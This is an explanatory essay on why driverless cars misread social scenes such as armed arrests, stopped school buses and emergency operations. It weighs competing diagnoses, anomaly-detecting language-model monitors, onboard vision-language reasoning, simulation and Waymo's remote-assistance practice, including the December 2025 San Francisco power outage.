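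This kind of training does little to teach a model about arrests. If one recorded scene in 100,000 were an armed arrest, a model that got every arrest wrong would lose only a thousandth of a percent of its score. Human ranking could correct this, but only if the examples people rank include arrests.

Even a perfect forecast of the most likely movements would not reveal the danger. In Los Angeles, a model that forecast everyone standing still for the next few seconds would have been right. The danger came from the less likely futures, in which the suspect ran, reached for a weapon or used the taxi as cover. To weight those futures correctly, a system has to represent why everyone is standing still.

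In its school bus recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote of its software predicting "the intended behavior of other agents". But a driver can intend a movement, such as pulling out, and also have a purpose, such as letting children board. Nothing in the report suggests that the software represented such a purpose.

### A missing cost in planning

A planner typically compares possible paths by adding up penalties for each, usually for collision risk, delay, and breaches of the traffic rules that engineers have written into the software. Waymo's 2026 account describes some of the company's checks. A separate safety layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and an AI "Critic" looks for faults ranging from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. The examples do not include staying away from a police operation, but Waymo does not present them as complete,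 and its school bus recall shows that the software also tries not to impede priority vehicles.

In an illustrative example, a car reaches an arrest and can either drive through the open lane or take a 90-second detour. If each second of delay carries a penalty of 0.01, the detour's penalty is 0.9. The open lane is wide and everyone is standing still, so the penalty for expected collision harm from driving through is only 0.0001. With these numbers, the detour's penalty is 9,000 times larger.

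Now add a harm of 1,000 if the scene is a police operation, and let *q* be the chance that it is. Driving through then costs

0.0001 + 1,000 × *q*.

The detour has the lower expected penalty when this exceeds 0.9, which happens when *q* is above about 0.0009, or roughly one in 1,100. Anyone who sees several patrol cars with flashing lights and a man lying face down would estimate a far higher chance. At 50 percent, the expected penalty for driving through is about 500.

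The planner's mistake is leaving out a cost. If that cost were included, even a poor estimate of *q* would lead it to choose the detour. If the true chance is 50 percent and the software puts it at 0.5 percent, the cost of driving through is still about 5, and the planner still takes the detour. Better estimates of collision risk would not help. Even if the planner had underestimated the collision harm a thousandfold, the corrected figure would be 0.1, and the car would still drive through.

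The size of the added harm is a judgment, but even large changes to it leave the conclusion the same. With a harm of 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.9 percent, and with a harm of 10 it is 9 percent. The scene in Los Angeles would have exceeded all of these thresholds. The choice of value matters more in milder scenes. If one in 500 patrol cars parked outside a café is there for a live operation, a car using a harm of 1,000 would go around every one of them. Passengers would soon object, and the company would need either a better estimate or a smaller penalty.

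A network that goes straight from sensor data to steering has no list of costs to add a term to, but its training can have the same gap. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and penalties, which Waymo's simulator and Critic supply for its driver. A drive past an arrest can be quick, smooth, legal and free of collisions. Unless the Critic penalizes such drives for some other reason, training will make them more likely.

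### How people read the movement of cars

Arrests are unusual, but drivers also find meaning in the ordinary movement of cars. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017) uses public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to study how drivers communicate through their cars' movements and interpret those of other cars. VICE describes related work in which Brown collected 93 videos, nine of them of Google's cars. Most showed the cars behaving well. In one exception, an automated car left a gap at a red light to keep a safe distance, and a human driver took it as an invitation to merge. In another, a Google car crept forward at a four-way stop to show that it was about to go, but it moved too little for the other driver to notice.

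Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen later analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) recounts one of their cases. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street with no crossing. A driverless car slowed as it approached, and the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family started to cross, the car began to move, and they jumped back onto the sidewalk.

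The car may have failed to interpret the wave, but it also failed to account for how the family would interpret its stopping. It stood still for 11 seconds, and they took that as permission to cross. A driving system's model of the world therefore has to include how other people see the car, which a list of surrounding objects leaves out.

Stopping in general raises the same problem. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses in traffic, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a car stops because its software is uncertain, everyone nearby still has to interpret the stop. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) likewise argues that cars in cities need to interact with people instead of falling back on a passive stop.

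These studies are good evidence of what kinds of misunderstanding occur, but poor evidence of how often. Enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, and many of the early clips show driver-assistance systems with a person at the wheel. The researchers also had no access to the software's records, so they could see that a car misjudged people but not at which stage the error occurred.

### Models that include other people's minds

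Some AI researchers are trying to build the missing part, a model of minds. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) reviews world models for robots and similar machines. It finds that existing research either represents the physical surroundings or predicts how they will change, and that neither approach models minds. This supports the claim about missing meaning, although the review covers a research field and not any company's cars.

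*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a system writes out people's hidden states of mind. In one puzzle, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the system must say where the first character believes it is. One language model turned each story into a structured record of the surroundings and of what each character observed, did and thought. Another model then answered questions, given both the story and the record.

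The records improved results in 30 of 35 combinations of model and task. On 600 questions about beliefs, OpenAI's o1 went from 83.5 to 93.2 percent correct, with 69 errors fixed and 10 new ones introduced. Its score rose more on a harder test about conversations that people leave and rejoin, from 41.5 to 62.3 percent. By analyzing the method's parts, the researchers traced the gains to the explicit record of mental states. The answering model already had the underlying information, since the record was derived from the story, but it did better once another model had spelled out what the characters believed.

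In driving, a record like this could include a construction worker's belief that the lane is closed. That belief is a reason to expect the worker to step out, which software would miss if it tracked only the position and speed of someone standing still behind a cone.

The evidence is still far from driving conditions, because the stories state who did what, while a car has to work this out from moving images, often at night. Newer language models may also gain less from the extra record than o1 did. And a model of minds would cover only part of what a driver needs, since drivers have to obey a school bus's stop arm whatever the bus driver is thinking.

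*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) takes the broader view that norms and institutions govern the social world alongside beliefs and intentions. It also stresses that people's beliefs about a social situation affect the situation itself, as when pranksters learn that a raised hand stops a robotaxi and start using the gesture to stop them.

### Three rival diagnoses

The planning example shows how three competing explanations for the failures differ. If the problem is missing understanding, the software does not represent police operations, so it has nothing that corresponds to *q*. If the problem is wrong priorities, the software represents the operation but gives it too little weight relative to avoiding delay or some other goal. If the problem is rare data, the software could represent the operation but has seen too few examples to estimate *q* well.

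Missy Cummings, an engineer who joined NHTSA as a senior safety adviser after late 2021, is a leading proponent of the first explanation. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argued in 2023 that the AI in these cars cannot "understand" a situation, its context or the unobserved factors that a person would consider. Her best evidence is the record of Cruise cars driving through active fire and rescue scenes. She also cites a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it expected an oncoming car to turn, although the oncoming car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car misjudged simple mechanics, so the example does not show that these systems lack a grasp of social meaning in particular.

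Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, reaches a similar conclusion by considering unusual cases. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he gives the example of a parade. A person with little experience of parades can still see a crowd and decide to wait, while a system that depends on similar examples may have no suitable response. A lack of examples is part of his explanation too, but he thinks more data will not solve the problem because nobody can list everything that might happen. He and Cummings were writing about the cars of 2023, before Waymo described vision-language models as part of its driving software.

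Waymo's own recall reports are the best evidence that wrong priorities cause some failures. The company blamed them for the school bus passes and named them as one of two causes of the construction-zone incursions. Waymo has some reason to prefer this diagnosis, since reordering two rules sounds easier than teaching a machine what a school bus is for. But it can see its logs, and its account of the bus passes is detailed.

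Waymo also makes the case for rare data, saying its simulator can produce events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers. Feldman and colleagues found independent evidence of a gap in recorded data. A well-known public collection of 100,000 driving images, about 27,500 taken at night, had no night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on. But Waymo's private data must be far richer, and the head of NHTSA disputes that emergency scenes are rare.

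Wrong priorities and misread intentions explain the school bus recall much better than a failure to recognize the scene does. The car at first responded to the bus correctly, and its software had a category for vehicles that do important work. The car then wrongly concluded that it was in the way. A shortage of training examples is a weak explanation, because school buses stop along the same streets every school day. Cummings or Marcus could fairly reply that a system that understood why the bus had stopped would never have had two rules in conflict, but that defines "understanding" so broadly that almost any mistake would count as a lack of it.

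Missing understanding explains the Los Angeles arrest better than wrong priorities do. Driving around the police vehicles is sensible if they are only obstacles, and there is no sign of a competing goal urgent enough to justify driving past a man held at gunpoint. Scarce data may have contributed, since few cars have encountered such a scene. Wrong priorities would be the better explanation only if the software had identified a police operation and gone ahead anyway.

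| Incident | Diagnosis that fits best | What would change that judgment |
|---|---|---|
| School bus passes in the recall, fall 2025 | Wrong priorities and misread intentions | Logs in which the software never registered the bus's signals |
| Pass on East Oltorf Street, January 2026 | Failure to recognize the signals, then a wrong human answer | Logs in which the software had identified the signals but gave the answer more weight |
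| Los Angeles arrest, November 2025 | Missing understanding | A police-scene warning that the planner outweighed |
| Freeway construction zones, 2026 | Both failed recognition and wrong priorities | A count showing that nearly all cases had one cause |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280, November 2026 | Missing understanding or rare data | Logs in which the software had identified the traffic break |

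The diagnoses also lead to different expectations about repairs. If the priorities are in the wrong order, correcting the order should end that type of failure. If the system has too little data, failures should fall steadily as the fleet gathers or simulates more examples. If the system lacks understanding, a repair should work in the scene it was made for but not in similar scenes.

Later events seem to fit the last of these diagnoses best. A year after Waymo fixed the school bus fault, it recalled its cars for the same kind of mistake with police hand signals. This isn't conclusive, because the software may handle buses and officers through separate rules that happened to have similar faults. Waymo's cars also passed school buses less often in Austin after the fix, but that fits the other two diagnoses as well.

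### What the logs would have to show

A single crash can fit all three diagnoses. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Articulated buses may have been rare in the training data, the software prioritized the wrong source, and a person would have known that the back half of a bus doesn't disappear. But engineers knew what to repair because Cruise disclosed what had happened inside the system.

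Internal records have helped locate failures before. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. *Savvy* (2024), summarizing the NTSB's findings, reports that the sensors detected her six seconds before the crash. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and did not determine that the car needed to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact. Since the sensors had detected her, the failure appears to lie in what the software did with the detections over those 4.7 seconds.

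The same kind of evidence exists for the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that several sensors indicated someone was under the vehicle, but the system did not recognize the situation. It then pulled over with the person underneath, a maneuver meant to make the car safer.

For the Los Angeles arrest, an investigator would need the list of objects the software had detected, including whether it had marked any vehicle as police or any lights as flashing. They would need any warning from the vision-language model and the time it arrived. The timing matters because Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, and the taxi was near the scene for at most 15 seconds. They would also need the predictions for each person, the planner's candidate paths, and the scores used to choose between them.

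Some of this may exist in a form people can read. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the vision-language model passing "semantics, rationales & text tokens" to the part of the system that produces driving actions. But Waymo's software also passes information between its parts as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning. Embeddings could represent an arrest even if no list of objects included it. The software could also write a rationale that mentions an arrest but has no effect on the path it chooses.

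A useful log of social scenes would also need entries that driving records may not contain. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) proposes a record for training conversational systems in which every step includes an estimate of the other party's state of mind. A similar entry in a driving log would show whether the software classified the officers as waiting, working or about to move.

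Replaying the recorded scene with one thing changed would avoid most of these difficulties. An engineer could keep every position and speed from Los Angeles but replace the patrol cars with delivery vans and the officers with pedestrians holding umbrellas. If the software chose the same path with nearly the same scores, the police had made no difference to it, whatever its embeddings or rationales contained. If the scores shifted clearly against the open lane but the car still took it, the fault would lie in its priorities. Waymo says its simulator can already change the layout of a scene and run "what if" versions of past drives, so the company could probably do this for the Los Angeles arrest, and NHTSA could ask for the result.

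## Can newer AI models recognize these scenes?

Optimists can argue that recognition is already solved, because a general AI model shown a photograph of an armed arrest will probably describe the officers, the drawn guns and the man on the ground, and add that traffic should keep away. On this view, a car running such a model would have the understanding that driving software seems to lack. To pursue this idea, some engineers use language models to watch for scenes that could mislead the car, some build vision-language models into the driving system, and others generate rare scenes for training and testing.

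### Watching for misleading scenes

A Tesla behind a truck once displayed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The truck was carrying real traffic lights that were switched off, so the software had identified the objects correctly but misjudged what they meant. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of familiar objects that misleads the system as a whole. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is another example. In both cases drivers can ignore the object because it is not where a road authority would put it to control traffic.

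Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that runs alongside the driving software. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects with brief notes on where they are, such as "near the road". A program puts the list into a prompt, and a language model reasons through it to decide whether anything in the scene could cause an error. The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that obeyed every stop sign and traffic light it detected.

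The monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies (92 percent). Two conventional methods, which look for uncertain detections or unusual-looking images, caught 30 and 48 percent. But the monitor also raised false alarms on 22 percent of normal observations, and on 46 percent of observations during ordinary drives past traffic lights. At two checks a second, a 22 percent rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds.

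Most of the errors came from the descriptions. In one case the object detector labeled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers gave the language model perfect descriptions taken from the simulator, it caught all 50 anomalies and false alarms fell to 8 percent. The same weakness would matter at an arrest, because a list such as "three cars, five people on the road" omits the facts the language model would need.

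Reasoning also takes time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 needed about 19 seconds to reason through a scene, so its system works in two stages. A small model first turns each observation into an embedding, which takes 0.028 seconds, and the system compares it with stored embeddings from the robot's ordinary experience. If none are similar enough, a large language model works out whether the unusual scene is dangerous.

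The robot must keep its escape routes open while it waits for the answer, so its planner computes a path to each of several fallback locations and keeps these paths identical for as long as the answer might take. This usually slows the robot down. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback location that the language model chose. With a planner that ignored the delay, it did so in 23 percent of cases, and with one that began planning an escape only after detecting the danger, it did so in 15 percent.

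This solution is harder to apply to a taxi. The drone's designers could choose a field and a parking lot in advance as safe places to land. At a fire, where a car can safely wait depends on what the crew needs, so the car must have some understanding of the scene before it can choose a fallback.

The fast check also measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. One version, which compared camera images directly, had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent when its stored images included the same simulated routes, but 57 percent on new routes. Such a check could go off constantly for a taxi in a new neighborhood and might miss an arrest involving ordinary cars and people.

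Others have since extended the idea. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adapted the fast check to ships' cameras. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied language models to real driving scenes and reported qualitative results.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave video directly to a vision-language model, without a separate description step. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second on a powerful graphics card by compressing the model and speeding up its calculations. On practice clips for the British driving theory test, the version that missed the fewest hazards caught 51 of 66 but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases.

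Runwal and colleagues want at least 80 percent of alarms to be real. They report that the system meets this goal, but their figure of 83 percent comes from still photographs of damaged roads. On video, only 38 percent of the alarms were real.

A monitor that only detects unusual scenes can't tell whether the car is handling them well. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares what the car does with what the scene requires. A vision-language model is given 2.5 seconds of video from before the car's decisive action and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The model then receives a short description of how the car moved and checks whether it is compatible with the prediction. If a charged fire hose lies across the lane, for example, the car should stop and wait until someone waves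 it through.

On 235 generated clips, this method classified the car's behavior correctly 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent when the same model assessed the video in one step. It missed 25 of the 110 clips with bad driving, compared with 51 for the one-step approach, but it wrongly flagged 15 of the 125 clips with good driving, compared with 9.

The average combines two kinds of mistake that the monitor caught at very different rates. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign. It caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is the kind of mistake a car makes when it drives over a fire hose.

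The hard part seems to be working out what the scene requires. Once the model had predicted an acceptable action, it correctly compared that action with the car's movement in 180 of 181 clips. But in an earlier trial, the best of eight models predicted exactly the right action in only 31 of 72 clips. The four possible actions don't include backing up or turning round, which a car in front of an ambulance may need to do.

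### Adding slow reasoning to fast control

A vision-language model can also be part of the driving software instead of monitoring it from outside. Waymo describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. It also describes a slow component, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets camera images of rare or complicated scenes. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

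In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the fast component identifies a lane as clear, and the slow component supplies the reason to avoid it. Vanhoucke's slides include similar advice from a vision-language model, to consider another route and "avoid the area entirely".

Waymo does not let the vision-language model control the car alone. It says such models are too slow and lack sufficient spatial awareness. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and that a car can't "hit refresh". The fast component presumably keeps driving while the slow one works, so a hint can affect only the plans made after it arrives. At 25 mph, a car travels 22 meters during a two-second delay.

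The models in Waymo's cars are also smaller than the ones in its data centers. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The optimist's photograph is evidence of what something like the teacher can do.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in video from several cameras and writes a short explanation linking what it has observed to a driving decision. A decoder then uses the explanation to produce the car's path for about the next six seconds.

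NVIDIA compared the reasoning model with a version that produced only a path. The reasoning model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. In road tests, it responded in 99 milliseconds.

NVIDIA has newer models for both the data center and the car. It says Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, and recommends it for cloud work such as teaching smaller models. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, whose reasoning part has only 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer in the car.

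| System | Time per answer | Distance traveled at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding step of the fast check (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.028 seconds | 0.3 m |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | 0.099 seconds | 1.1 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge (NVIDIA) | 0.16 to 0.19 seconds | 1.8 to 2.1 m |
| Video monitor (Runwal and colleagues) | About 0.5 seconds | 5.6 m |
| GPT-4 reasoning step by step (Sinha and colleagues) | 18.9 seconds | 211 m |
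| Action monitor (Adejumo and colleagues) | 46.9 seconds | 524 m |

These systems ran on different computers and did different tasks, and Adejumo and colleagues did not design theirs to run live. Still, the table shows that some models can now reason about a scene fast enough to drive. The Waymo taxi spent up to 15 seconds near the arrest in Los Angeles, so a half-second delay would not have mattered much.

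Alpamayo 2 Edge is fast partly because it writes out its reasoning only when needed. At a social hazard, deciding when reasoning is needed may be the hardest part because, as with Anscombe's exceptions, the model first has to detect a reason to look. When the lane past an arrest is wide and clear, the driving looks easy, so the model may never start to reason about the scene.

A system can score well without any written reasoning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only system with 68 million parameters that outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have 10 billion each, in NVIDIA's own simulator. Either written reasoning adds little to ordinary driving or the simulator seldom includes scenes that call for it, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores.

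KE:SAI also explains why a network can learn to keep driving at its current speed, a habit that would be dangerous at social hazards. In most recorded driving, a car's speed changes little from one moment to the next, so a network can do well in training by keeping the same speed. Such a network might drive past an arrest simply because it was already moving. To prevent this, KE:SAI trained its network to interpret images first and gave it the car's speed only at a later stage.

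### Generating scenes that cars rarely meet

The Waymo World Model, a simulator, could supply scenes that the fleet has hardly ever recorded. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can describe the scene they want in words. The simulator can also turn ordinary video into a simulated drive, so Waymo might be able to start from the bystander's video of the Los Angeles arrest.

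Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. None shows a police operation, an officer directing traffic or a panicking crowd. Waymo may simulate such scenes privately, but its published examples are mostly evidence about physical hazards and strange objects.

Generated video can also show behavior that nobody could safely film at a real fire. Adejumo and colleagues used NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model to produce each scenario both with the car behaving well and with it behaving badly. Human reviewers did a lot of checking for errors in the objects, the setting and the car's action, and the researchers regenerated or discarded clips that failed.

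When a scene is used to train a driver, the people in it also have to respond to the car. Waymo contrasts replayed recordings, in which traffic doesn't react to the car, with closed-loop simulation, in which other road users do. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's driving performance by 48.9 percent over the best version without it. This is a large gain in overall performance, but it doesn't show how the model handles police or crowds.

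A simulator can learn realistic reactions for ordinary traffic from millions of recorded examples, but the reactions of officers and crowds are harder to get right. If engineers script an officer's behavior, the simulated officer will do only what they thought of. If a network learns the behavior from traffic recordings, it has few examples. General video contains more arrests, but some are from films, where actors stay in position for the camera.

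How much the reactions matter depends on the scene. At an arrest, the car should stay away, so the simulator mainly needs to get the appearance right, and the training has to penalize driving into the scene. But an officer directing traffic responds to the car. If a driver ignores a wave, the officer may wave harder, walk up to the car or step in front of it. If a simulated officer only repeats the gesture, the driving system can't learn what those responses mean.

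Waymo could test the simulated reactions against its own records. Engineers could hide the last ten seconds of real encounters with officers, generate many possible endings, and count how often these include what the officer actually did. A good result would be much better evidence that the simulator can teach a car to deal with people than realistic images are.

### Scores on rare scenes

LingoQA scores a model's answers to questions about driving scenes, while other benchmarks test how well a model drives. Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first on LingoQA among nearly 40 models, 15.1 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in NVIDIA's tests. That result is weak evidence of how a car using the model would drive.

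Fail2Drive is of the second kind. It uses simulated cases that the tested systems have not trained on, such as animals crossing and completely blocked roads. The driving model in *BLUE* (2026) succeeded in 59.0 percent of these cases, up from 55.0 percent for the model it was based on. A planner that received the true state of the scene from the simulator succeeded in 95.3 percent. So most of the scenes are drivable, and much of the gap between the model and the planner probably comes from interpreting camera images, though the planner may also have better driving rules.

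*SteerVLA* (2026) gives separate scores for two kinds of scene that have caused trouble on real roads. On ten simulated routes through construction zones, its driving score was 96.5 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for an earlier model. On five routes where the car had to yield to an emergency vehicle, the improvement was smaller, from 70 to 76, though five routes are too few for a firm conclusion. The construction zones mostly test whether a car can get around a changed layout and merge back into traffic, so the high score there doesn't show that the model would stay out of a closed lane that looks clear.

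*nuReasoning* (2026) builds its benchmark from real footage of rare scenes, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to search driving logs for them and sort them into types, including emergency vehicles, roadworks and traffic-control anomalies. An arrest has no type of its own and would probably count as an emergency-vehicle scene. The benchmark may also leave out scenes whose meaning Gemini fails to recognize.

### From one photograph to a week of driving

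Newer models can probably recognize an arrest in a photograph that centers on it, when someone asks them what is happening. But a car's camera may record the same arrest as a few dark shapes between flashing lights at the edge of the image, with nobody asking the model what is happening.

Success on still images may not carry over to video either. Runwal and colleagues compared a heavily compressed version of their model with a less compressed one. The heavily compressed version did slightly better on photographs of damaged roads, but on driving video it caught only 7 of 66 hazards, while the less compressed version caught 50.

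False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which is about 133,000 hours at an average of 15 mph. Checking the scene twice a second would mean about 960 million checks a week. At the 8 percent false-alarm rate that Elhafsi and colleagues measured with perfect descriptions, there would be about 77 million false alarms a week.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the fleet encounters 100 arrests in a week and the monitor catches 90 of them. At one false alarm per million checks, it would also raise about 960 false alarms, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. That is good enough if the response is mild. In the earlier planning example, a 90-second detour was worthwhile when the chance of a police operation was above about one in 1,100. By that standard, the monitor would still be useful with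 about 100,000 false alarms a week, or one in every 10,000 checks.

In most of the published tests, the false-alarm rate is between 5 and 50 percent, which is hundreds or thousands of times too high. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several positive checks in a row. If errors were independent, a monitor with an 8 percent error rate would make five errors in a row only about once in 300,000 tries. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a billboard that misleads the model once will probably mislead it five times. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better than the old or small ones in these tests, but the monitor would need a model small enough to run in a car.

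A correct description of a scene is useful only if it changes what the car does. Reinforcement learning made Alpamayo-R1's actions 37 percent more consistent with its written reasoning, so before that training its actions must often have failed to match its reasoning.

The right action also depends on where the car is when the description arrives. Thirty meters before the arrest in Los Angeles, the taxi could have stopped or turned away. Once it was beside the suspect, the safest choice was probably to keep driving. A simple rule to stop for police operations would have kept the passenger in the line of fire.

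## Does asking a remote human solve the problem?

A driverless car can send a remote person a question about a scene that its software can't interpret. In principle, this works well for social hazards, because most people recognize an arrest or a road closure at a glance. But the software has to detect when it needs help, the question has to cover what matters, and someone has to be available and answer correctly.

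### What happens when a car asks

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated February 17, 2026, Waymo said that a car contacts a remote agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Agents don't watch the cars between requests. They wait in a pool, and the system gives each request to a free agent certified for that type of task.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a screen that shows the agent live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind to see how the scene developed.

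In most exchanges, the car sends a question and a remote agent answers it. At roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones, for example, the question might be which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to follow. In one of Waymo's examples, a car had to make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars normally stay out of private driveways, but the agent's guidance allowed this one to use a driveway.

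The software makes the final driving decision. It keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and it can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In another example, a car delayed following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo's agents can't steer or brake. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. By the date of the letter, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

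Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The most senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police and works only in the United States. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February, or one agent for every 43 cars. By November it had 4,488, which would be one agent for every 64 if staffing had stayed the same.

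A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American center, and 250 milliseconds if the center is abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the agent must spend most of that time looking and deciding. Markey also asked for the worst case, which Waymo did not give in its letter.

### How rarely do the cars need help?

Waymo says its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests themselves before an agent answers. It also says requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, but it treats the actual rate as a trade secret.

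The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars get answers. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, so they could have received at most about one answer every three miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since agents have idle time and other tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean.

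Remote help can matter a great deal even if it is rarely needed. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. The software needed to stop the car, but a person could better explain the accident to a dispatcher.

Independent auditors from the certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's program in 2025. They spent several days at one of its centers and confirmed that its training and practices followed industry guidelines. Their findings are good evidence that the program is orderly, but they don't show how often the agents answer correctly.

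### When the answer can't help

If a car's software misreads a scene with confidence, nothing prompts it to request help from a remote human. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the taxi in Los Angeles requested help before driving past the arrest. An open lane that makes the driving look easy can prevent such a request, just as it can prevent an onboard model from starting to reason.

Constant human monitoring could catch some of these cases, but it would take far more staff. If one person could watch ten cars, Waymo would have needed 300 people on duty in February just to monitor them. Making the software ask for help more readily is cheaper, but agents would have more requests to handle.

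A correct answer can also be useless if the question is too narrow. If the taxi in Los Angeles had asked which lanes were open, an agent could have truthfully indicated the lane beside the suspect. Likewise, an agent who can only answer yes or no about a school bus's signals can't warn that a child is about to cross. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which encourages them to answer the question they were given and move on.

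Narrow questions are useful because agents can answer them quickly and Waymo can check the answers. A simple improvement would be a "something else is wrong here" button that would keep the car where it is, if that is safe, and alert the Event Response Team. Waymo may already have something like this, though its public descriptions don't mention it.

Agents also make mistakes. In January 2026, one wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus's signals. Agents join a scene partway through and usually stay for only seconds. The 3D picture can also mislead them, because it shows what the software detected and may leave out what it missed. Sound could help at an arrest, where officers may be shouting orders. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its agents have access to the sound its cars pick up, while Waymo mentioned only pictures in its description.

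Sometimes advice is not enough. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting, a police officer had to drive it away. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* concluded that companies need better remote oversight to get cars out of danger quickly. Tesla gives its remote staff more direct control. As a last resort, they can drive a stopped or nearly stopped car at up to 10 mph, which Tesla says avoids waiting for a first responder or a field worker. But remote driving depends much more on a fast, reliable connection than giving advice does.

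### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, but in some cases the cars also requested confirmation from a remote agent that they could go.

Waymo (2026) described what followed to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stayed at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots.

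Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Waymo claimed at a January 9 hearing that the number of stops was confidential, but released it three weeks later.

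The cars handled most of the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. In a large outage with hundreds of cars, the checks caused cars to block the road.

The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

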